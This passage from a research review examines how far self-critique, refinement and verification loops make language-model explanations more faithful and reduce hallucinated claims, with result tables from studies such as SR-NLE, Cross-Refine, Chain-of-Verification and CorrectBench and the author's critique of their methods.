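| 2 | divorced, professional occupation |
| 3 | bachelor's degree, 19 hours a week |
| 4 | self-employed, female |
| 5 | doctorate |

GPT-4o wrote that divorced people earn more even in the same occupation, but the only counterfactual in which the man was divorced also changed his occupation. It recommended self-employment without mentioning that the counterfactual that made him self-employed also changed his gender to female. He might well have wanted to contest a prediction that depended on his gender. GPT-4o also wrote that working more hours can help, although none of the counterfactuals increased his hours and two cut them sharply.

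The system did include one check, in which GPT-4o first listed the causes it had found and wrote a short program to count how many counterfactuals fitted each one. The program correctly found one counterfactual with a divorce, but it didn't check what else had changed in that record.

### Rebuilding a counterfactual from its explanation

Fredes and Vitrià evaluated the explanations with what they call a closed-loop test. GPT-4o receives the original record, a description of the dataset and the finished explanation, but not the counterfactuals. It must then write a new record that the classifier will place above $50,000. Despite the test's name, nothing goes back to the generator for revision.

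Across 100 people, 72% to 93% of the rebuilt records reached the desired class, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals explained. The test can detect an explanation that is too vague to act on or that recommends changes in the wrong direction.

The test didn't detect any of the errors in the example. GPT-4o rebuilt the man's record with a bachelor's degree, self-employment and a professional job, and left him married. This record passed, so the false statement about divorce had no effect on the result. An explanation needs only one good suggestion to pass, whatever else it contains. The test also can't detect an omission, such as the change of gender, because the rebuilt record doesn't have to match any of the original counterfactuals.

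GPT-4o can also predict without an explanation that graduates in professional jobs tend to earn more. Fredes and Vitrià report no run in which it wrote the record with no explanation or with a deliberately wrong one, so it is unclear how much of the 93% depends on the explanations' content.

### Merging several drafts

A stricter test compares each feature change in the explanation with the real one. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to small language models that explain counterfactuals from tables. One model writes three independent drafts. A second model, the refiner, receives the original record, the counterfactual and the drafts, and merges the drafts into one explanation. The refiner is supposed to identify where the drafts disagree, so there is no separate critique. The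 researchers trained both models on examples from a larger, 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Each model also had to list every changed feature with its old and new values. The table shows the share of explanations whose list was entirely correct, for census income records and *Titanic* passenger records.

| Dataset | Model that wrote the drafts | One draft, no refiner | Merged by Qwen 2.5 3B | Merged by DeepSeek-R1 7B |
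|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 98.0% | 75.5% |
| Income | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 94.5% | 97.0% | 70.0% |
| Income | Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.8% | 99.5% | 75.0% |
| Income | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 85.5% | 97.0% | 71.5% |
| *Titanic* | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| *Titanic* | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 47.0% | 78.5% | 55.5% |
| *Titanic* | Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.5% | 73.7% | 56.5% |
| *Titanic* | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 28.0% | 77.5% | 55.0% |

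Giorgi and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the share of correct lists doubled. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 98.8% on the same data with a single draft, so most of that gain seems to come from giving the task to a better model. On the *Titanic* data, though, the same model did better as a refiner than alone.

With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as refiner, the accuracy of the merged explanations stays between 70% and 76% on the income data and at about 55% on the *Titanic* data, whichever model wrote the drafts. The refiner has both records in its prompt, so it may be working out the changes again instead of correcting the drafts. With two other refiners included, merging lowered the share of correct lists in 14 of the 32 combinations of dataset, draft writer and refiner.

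The measure covers only the list of changes, not the written explanation. Giorgi and colleagues assume that errors in the list indicate errors in the text, but the text can contain errors even when the list is correct. In their example, a 33-year-old man's counterfactual changes his marital status, occupation and race. One draft explanation gives "older age" as a reason for the higher prediction, although he is 33 in both records. The refiner corrected this error by removing the claim.

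The refiner then named occupation as the main cause, reasoning that white-collar jobs usually pay more, but occupation may not have been what determined the classifier's prediction. The classifier was a decision tree that applies at most four tests to each person, so anyone could trace the man's path and see which features mattered. The paper reports no such check, even though the true reasons for a classifier's prediction are rarely this easy to find.

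Fifteen people rated the merged explanations 4.4 out of 5 for overall clarity and coherence, compared with 3.0 for single drafts from the smallest model. These ratings measure readability, not accuracy, and Giorgi and colleagues warn that such narratives could be persuasive but subtly inaccurate.

### Checking prose against a table of reasons

He and Martens come closest to directly counting errors before and after revision, but their system explains predictions with SHAP rather than counterfactuals. SHAP produces a table of how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, and a language model turns the four most important rows into a short narrative.

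In each round, a language model reads the narrative and extracts each feature's importance rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and reports any errors by feature and type. The narrator then revises the text. This repeats until the program finds no errors or the rounds run out.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one error fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. A version in which a critic also explains how to fix each error left 9 faulty narratives, although He and Martens had expected it to do better. When a program wrote those instructions, 8 remained, so naming the error was apparently enough for a strong model.

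The improvement looks larger than it would be in normal use because an older DeepSeek model wrote the first drafts and the researchers deliberately chose the worst of its four runs. Claude may also have fixed some errors simply because it writes better than the DeepSeek model.

He and Martens use a scoring rule that counts a missing value as correct. If a draft states that a student goes out 5 times when the record has 4, replacing "5 times" with "often" removes the error by making the narrative vaguer. The evaluator also makes mistakes, sometimes reporting errors in correct narratives. To reduce these mistakes, He and Martens had five different models read each narrative and took a majority vote, which improved the results for four of the five narrators tested.

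Two further versions added an agent that suggests smoother wording. These versions had no early stopping, so they kept revising narratives that were already correct. With Claude, the accuracy of the rankings fell on four of the five datasets. The cause could be the stylistic advice or the lack of early stopping, since both changed together.

The method assumes the SHAP table describes the classifier accurately. It can correct an explanation that misreports the table, but if the table is misleading, the loop will revise the explanation to match it.

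### SR-NLE: criticism in words, or a list of words

When a language model explains its own prediction, there is no such table to copy from. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova describe SR-NLE, a loop in which one model criticises and revises its own explanations. In the same notation as Self-Refine, it has four steps:

- answer: y = M(p_ans ‖ x)
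- explanation: e₀ = M(p_exp ‖ x ‖ y)
- feedback: f, in one of the forms below
- revision: eᵣ = M(p_ref ‖ x ‖ y ‖ eᵣ₋₁ ‖ f)

The last two steps repeat for up to three rounds. The answer y never changes, so the model can't make the task easier by explaining a different answer.

The feedback takes one of two forms. In the first, the model assesses in writing whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what is missing. In the second, the model receives a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer and has to work them into the explanation. The list can come from asking the model to rank the words, from its attention weights, or from integrated gradients, which estimate how strongly each word affects the output. The last two methods measure the model directly and don't depend on its self-report. The list stays the same in every round.

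The evaluation uses the inserted-word test by Atanasova and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote 20 altered versions of each of 1,000 inputs per dataset. Wang and Atanasova then ran the full loop on every altered input with a changed prediction, and computed:

unfaithfulness = explanations that omit the inserted word / inputs with a changed prediction

The table gives this rate after three rounds, averaged over four models for each dataset and over three datasets for each model.

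| | First explanation | Written criticism | Words, by asking | Words, by attention | Words, by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the nonsensical sentence | 71% | 62% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| Common-sense questions | 48% | 43% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Sentence pairs | 46% | 38% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Falcon3 7B | 47% | 42% | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 49% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 51% | 42% | 42% | 43% |
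| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 47% | 35% | 32% | 34% |
| All | 55% | 48% | 37% | 36% | 36% |

Every kind of feedback helped on average, and the word lists helped much more than written criticism, which slightly raised the failure rate for Falcon on sentence pairs. Even in the best case, more than a third of the explanations still failed, and half failed when the model had to spot the nonsensical sentence.

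Most of the improvement came in the first round. With lists from attention weights, the average rate fell from 54.8% to 38.5% in that round and to 36.0% by the third. In some combinations the rate rose again after the first round. For Mistral on common-sense questions, it went from 40.3% to 42.0%.

Wang and Atanasova also tried sampling 20 explanations and keeping the most typical one, which lowered the average to 49.7% without any criticism. Written criticism was only about two points better overall, and no better on sentence pairs. As with counterfactuals, much of the benefit of criticism may come from writing more versions.

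### What the inserted-word test rewards

The test is poorly suited to comparing the two kinds of feedback. An explanation passes if the inserted word appears anywhere in it, so one that copied out the whole input would always pass. With word-list feedback, the model is instructed to use particular words from the input. A good list is likely to include an inserted word that changed the prediction, so giving the model that list comes close to telling it how to pass.

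In the earlier blue suit example, a model with "blue" on its list might write that a man is not a tall person in a blue suit. This explanation passes the test but gives the same bad reason as before. The test also wrongly fails an explanation that refers to "the colour of the suit".

Some of the paper's results fit this concern. In a smaller trial, the unfaithfulness rate fell steadily as the lists grew from one word to nine. Explanations also grew longer over the rounds as the rate fell. Length can't fully explain the gains, because written criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest gains. The paper doesn't include a control that uses a list of randomly chosen input words, which would be a useful comparison, especially since random words did so well in iFlip.

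The rates are also based on a small share of the inputs, because insertions that don't change a prediction provide no information about faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Between 2% and 15% of the insertions changed a prediction, and for Falcon on nonsensical sentences only 392 of 20,000 did. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which applies a similar test to images, warns that results can become unstable when such changes are rare.

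SR-NLE is therefore good evidence that feedback makes models name influential words more often. That is useful because a reader who never sees the word "blue" cannot find the cause. SR-NLE is weaker evidence that the revised explanations give fewer wrong reasons.

### A second model as critic

*Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) gave the critic's role to another language model. The generator answers a question and explains its answer. The critic decides whether the explanation needs improvement and writes feedback and a suggested explanation. The generator then revises its explanation once, with the feedback and the suggested explanation in its prompt. The experiments used Qwen2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B in both roles, on common-sense questions, sentence pairs and medical claims. The baseline was Self-Refine, which has no suggested explanation.

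Cross-Refine generally scored better than Self-Refine on the first two tasks. On medical claims, it usually did worse when the critic was a different model, but better when one model played both roles. The researchers suspect that general-purpose models lack the medical knowledge to give good feedback, and that wrong feedback can make an explanation worse.

The automatic scores measure either an explanation's similarity to ones written by people or the errors another language model finds in it. Neither shows whether the explanation describes what caused the generator's answer. In a small user study, people also judged whether each explanation contained hallucination or misinformation. The table gives the average of their judgments, where 1 means no rater found either.

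| Generator and task | Self-Refine | Same model as critic | Other models as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, common sense | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Llama 3, common sense | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.75 |
| Qwen2, medical claims | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Llama 3, medical claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.50 |

A different model never did better as critic than the generator itself, so any gain Cross-Refine made over Self-Refine on this measure came from the added steps rather than from using a second model. The scores are very rough, however. Two people rated each of ten explanations, which should give averages in steps of 0.05, yet every score is a multiple of 0.25. The raters also had no medical training.

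Wang, Anikina and colleagues conclude that the feedback and the suggested explanation are both essential, but their test results are less clear. They report that BLEURT, one of their three scores, fell sharply without the suggestion. In fact it rose from −0.97 to −0.72, which is an improvement because higher BLEURT scores are better. A second score also improved, so only the third supports their conclusion about suggestions.

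A more basic problem with using the method to explain predictions is that it can change the prediction. In the paper's main example, the generator is asked where you would borrow coffee and answers "convenience store". The critic's feedback is that you don't borrow from a shop, and the generator then corrects both its explanation and its answer. This improves the answer, but the user no longer gets an explanation of why the model first answered "convenience store".

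The revised texts were also generally closer to the critic's suggestion than to the generator's first draft. A critic that sees only the question and the draft can suggest a sensible reason for an answer, but it has no information about why the generator gave that answer. The revised explanation could therefore be accurate about the world but wrong about the generator's reason. Similarly, in rationale-first prompting, reasons that matched human judgement didn't produce more valid counterfactuals.

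### Whether explanations help people predict a model

If no test can establish the true reason, researchers can ask instead whether an explanation is useful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes that a good explanation should let people infer what the model would do on other inputs, and that these inferences should be correct. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares two predictions by the same observer P about a model's answer to an altered input x′:

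without explanation: P(x, y, x′)
with explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

If the second is right more often, the explanation e was useful.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

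A two-point gain could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study has limited power to detect small effects. The rise in confidence is much larger, so on this evidence the explanations mainly made people more confident in predictions that were about as accurate as before.

Language models acting as the observers gained far more, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They seem to have been allowed not to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips, so improvements measured with model observers may not carry over to people.

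The participants' written comments help show why usefulness and truth can differ. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up. A true explanation can still be unhelpful if the follow-up changes something the explanation doesn't cover. Some explanations misled people who had been right. One compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as evidence of how GPT-4 would judge police officers, although the comparison didn't determine the answer.

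Results with other tasks conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations help predict models' behaviour. It takes its altered inputs from real records that differ in a few features, and argues that random word insertions, like those in SR-NLE's test, are often irrelevant. Karvonen and colleagues found that ordinary self-explanations did not help five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations produced after training helped the weaker observers, but their confident, specific claims about counterfactuals were often wrong and misled the stronger ones.

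Critiques that lead the model to add detail could have the same effect, by turning a vague explanation into a specific false one. Wang and Atanasova suggest that future work test whether explanations help predict a model's behavior, so it is still unknown whether SR-NLE's revisions would make readers better informed or only more confident.

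## What tests of self-correction on factual text and reasoning show

Researchers who study the revision of factual text usually count false statements before and after revision. Studies of counterfactuals seldom include such counts, so the experiments on factual text are the best evidence on whether self-criticism removes hallucinations. In related tests on mathematics and logic, researchers count wrong answers instead. The results conflict, and much of the conflict is due to differences in how good the first answer was and whether the model could check it.

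### Chain-of-Verification

An early success came from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 65B check its own drafts, without outside information, in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. In the paper's example, the question asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton.
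2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that test its claims, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. The model answers those questions, in this case with Chicago.
4. The model rewrites the draft in light of the answers and leaves her out.

The versions of the method differ in what the prompt contains at step 3. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass, with the draft in the prompt. The two-step version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt. For biographies, the researchers also tried an extra step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and flags contradictions.

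The table shows average counts for 56 questions that asked for lists of people. It also shows results for biographies, where a separate program checked each statement against retrieved text.

| Version | False names per list | Correct names per list | Biography statements supported | Statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 2.95 | 0.59 | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 0.98 | 0.41 | 60.8% | 12.8 |
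| Two-step | 0.68 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.79 | 0.38 | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The joint version removed two thirds of the false names, and hiding the draft from the model raised the share to 77%. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the difference to a model's tendency to repeat a false claim when it can see it in its own draft. But revision also removed more than a third of the correct names, which they call a relatively small reduction.

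Revision removed less correct material from the biographies. Multiplying the last two columns shows that the version with comparison cut unsupported statements from roughly 7.3 per draft to 3.5, while supported statements fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. On a set of 418 factual questions with several answers each, the factored version found more of the correct answers than the first draft.

The method works because Llama was more accurate when it answered individual questions, getting about 70% right, than when it drafted lists, where about 17% of the names were correct. Open questions worked somewhat better than yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

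### Reasoning without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reports much worse results for reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each question, then reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In separate runs, the researchers used the known correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, as some earlier studies had done.

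| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With the loop ended at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, questions combining several facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
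| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Self-review lowered accuracy in every row. The large drop on common-sense questions is probably due to their multiple-choice format. The wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it to pick a different option. The format may also inflate the last column, because telling the model that its answer is wrong rules out an option.

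The paper also compares repeated sampling with debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% on school arithmetic and a majority vote reached 88.2%. A majority vote among only three responses reached 82.5%.

Some earlier gains depended on a poor first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, which asks for text containing a required set of words, revision had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When researchers stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

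### What counts as a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues argue that a test of self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give with the information available when it revises. A system that searches the web only when revising breaks this rule, because it could have searched before answering. Feedback from running a program is fair, since it's hard to use a program's output to improve its first draft.

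By this standard, the classifier's label in iFlip is fair feedback, because the classifier can't label a draft before it is written. But the lists of influential words also come from the original text, so the generator could have had one before its first draft, as it does in CGG. A strict test of word-list feedback would give the generator the list for both the first draft and the revision.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its answers in general. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing the feedback rather than using it. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few unusually suitable tasks. One such task, used to test Chain-of-Verification, was listing names, where the model can check each name separately.

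### CorrectBench and later comparisons

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers eleven correction methods and models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with about 100 questions from each dataset. The table shows the average score before correction and the change in percentage points afterwards. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification use only the model's own knowledge, while RARR searches for evidence.

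| Dataset | First answer | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8% | +4.7 | +2.3 | −11.2 | +7.2 | +4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | +1.1 | −1.4 | −16.1 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 18.6% | +22.1 | +18.9 | +0.7 | +8.3 | +18.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | +5.3 | +5.8 | −18.8 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
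| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2% | +8.2 | +9.9 | −12.9 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1% | +6.7 | +4.2 | −10.1 | +6.2 | +7.7 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that external correction generally improves results more than intrinsic correction. That conclusion depends heavily on Reflexion, which was designed to use tools and did badly without them. Self-Refine, an intrinsic method, did at least as well as RARR, an external one, on five of the six datasets.

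I would be cautious about the largest gains.

GPQA questions normally offer four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The average first score was only 18.6%, and two small Qwen and Llama models scored below 10%. Many first answers may have been unusable rather than wrong, and if so, revision partly made up for a weak first prompt. The benchmark also does not compare revision with repeated sampling, and it measures accuracy rather than the number of false statements.

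Another test shows how much the gain from revision depends on the accuracy of the first answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied Chain-of-Verification to answers that Tie and colleagues had already sorted into right and wrong. On HotpotQA, it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Claude's own first answers on HotpotQA were 88.3% correct, so revision at those rates would raise its accuracy only to about 88.5%. On GPQA, where its first answers were 32.3% correct, the rates measured on that benchmark would raise its accuracy to about 51%. The sorted answers seem to have come from several models, so Claude's rates on its own answers may differ.

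Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. One of the largest gains, Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on school arithmetic, again started from a suspiciously low score. The same model scored 81.6% on that dataset with CorrectBench's plain prompt. In Zhang's test, revision also made 19.1% of the model's initially correct answers wrong.

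Zhang also trained a predictor to decide from the first answer whether a revision was worthwhile. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the predictor decided whether to revise. Zhang calls these results exploratory because some run records are incomplete.

Self-review works best where the model can check an answer by reading it. Stav and colleagues gave five models logic puzzles that required setting each variable in a formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Self-review removed about 66% of the errors on average and changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the puzzles. On two sets of difficult general questions, it did so in up to 13.25% of cases. Across the subtasks of one benchmark, the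 average gain was larger where models could verify answers more easily (a rank correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-review with sampling more answers, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

Stronger models often gain less from self-correction. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, barely improved with any correction method, probably because it already corrects itself while answering. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, apparently because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to fix.

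### Longer reasoning and invented facts

Reasoning models review their work before they answer, so researchers can test whether more review reduces false statements. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered factual questions without search and could decline to answer. Longer reasoning is different from a separate round of revision, but the study measures false answers directly.

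For most models, longer reasoning didn't reduce false answers. On a set of short factual questions, the share of false answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for Grok-3 mini and one of the small DeepSeek models.

These changes mostly reflect whether a model attempted an answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers, 95.0% were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Of the false answers that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning more, 93.1% became refusals and the rest became correct answers. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that date, inventing details to support it.

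Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what such review can achieve. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, and R̂ the final response after any number of queries to that model. Then:

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

Reconsidering an obscure date can't give a model more information about it than the model already had, but searching can. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, more reasoning cut GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers from 16.6% to 8.0% when it could search, but raised the rate by more than 10 percentage points when it couldn't.

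Other studies suggest that the type of question matters too. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others. But gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, the reverse of its trend in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by careful reading, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions that required working out what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

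Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined models' reasoning on questions about internet standards. Reasoning chains that ended in a hallucination contained 9.3 moments of explicit reflection on average, compared with 4.4 in chains that ended correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors, but harder questions could also cause both more reflection and more errors. Their editing experiment is more informative, because correcting the reasoning partway through reversed the hallucinated outcome in only 22.5% of cases.

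None of this establishes that training models to reason makes them less truthful. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found no matched comparison in 58 sources showing that an intervention improved reasoning while making factual claims less reliable. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), says the question is debated and reports that the answer seems to depend on the full training sequence.

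### Correction against a source

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) follows individual false claims through a loop with external feedback. A verifier compares each claim with the guidelines, and the system rewrites the claims that the verifier refutes. In an audited sample, the system corrected 38 of 59 genuine hallucinations. In another 15 cases, the verifier refuted a true claim and the rewrite made it false.

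The loop still removed far more errors than it created. The first answers contained 284 genuine hallucinations, and the final ones contained 49 genuine errors, 17 of which came from the corrections. The paper describes the reduction as roughly an order of magnitude, but these totals differ by a factor of nearly six. When a claim was medically defensible but missing from the guidelines, the system also tended to make it weaker and vaguer until it passed the verifier.

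Even a correct list of errors doesn't guarantee a good repair. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), researchers gave each model the false statements that a judge had flagged in its answer. Every model except Llama 3.2 3B used them, and GPT-5.4-mini improved most. Qwen3 32B reduced its contradictions of known facts by 19% but fabricated as much as before.

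Without such a list, the model also has to notice its errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui on 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's text. The average "blind spot rate" was 64.5%. The models Tsui tested weren't reasoning models, so the rate may be lower for newer systems. Guey and Bougault found no such effect of authorship, but their models only had to accept or reject a ready-made fix.

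### Training models to check themselves

Training can make self-correction more useful. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash without self-correction training never improved on its first attempt at competition mathematics over ten attempts. A version trained to improve its answer on the second attempt kept improving slightly on later attempts, then levelled off. Tie and colleagues also report large gains from fine-tuning, but they compare several base models with a single baseline score, so some of the gain may come from the choice of model.

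In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained eight small models to check their answers to factual questions within one response, using a method similar to Chain-of-Verification. The model answers the question, writes and answers a related one, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question conflict, it declines to answer.

With one version of the training, Gemma 2 9B's false answers to trivia questions fell from 22.0% to 10.0%. Its correct answers also fell, from 77.0% to 74.7%, and it declined to answer most of the remaining questions. Correct answers fell in all eight models. The training therefore taught the models when to withhold an answer, which reduces hallucination but doesn't give them the facts they lack.

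The training examples had to include false answers for the model to check. Altinisik and colleagues left the false stages out of the training loss to avoid teaching the model those falsehoods. The benefit is less clear than they suggest. Without this exclusion, five of the eight models gave fewer false answers, although those five also gave fewer correct ones.

### Applying these results to counterfactuals

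The limit Zhao and colleagues prove applies differently to a false flip. When a model explains itself, one query in a fresh context is enough to get the label it gives the counterfactual, but repeated queries can never retrieve a date it didn't learn. When the explained model is a separate classifier, the classifier's output supplies the missing information, as search did for GPT-5 mini.

One of Stav and colleagues' tasks resembles writing a self-generated counterfactual. In the word game Codenames, a model chose a one-word clue and also played the guesser who interpreted it. To improve a clue, the model had to predict how it would respond as the guesser. Self-review produced a statistically detectable gain for only two of the five models, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, did worse. All five had improved on the logic puzzles, where they could check an answer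 by reading it.

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests of Chain-of-Verification, verification worked less well when the model could see its draft, which is another reason to check counterfactuals in a fresh context. Yes-or-no questions also worked less well than open ones. Asking the generator whether its rewritten review is now negative would combine a visible draft with a yes-or-no question.

The method also suits the accompanying explanation's claims about the input, since a checker can compare each claim with the record. The cardiology results suggest that such a loop would remove many unsupported claims, but that a faulty checker would damage some true ones.
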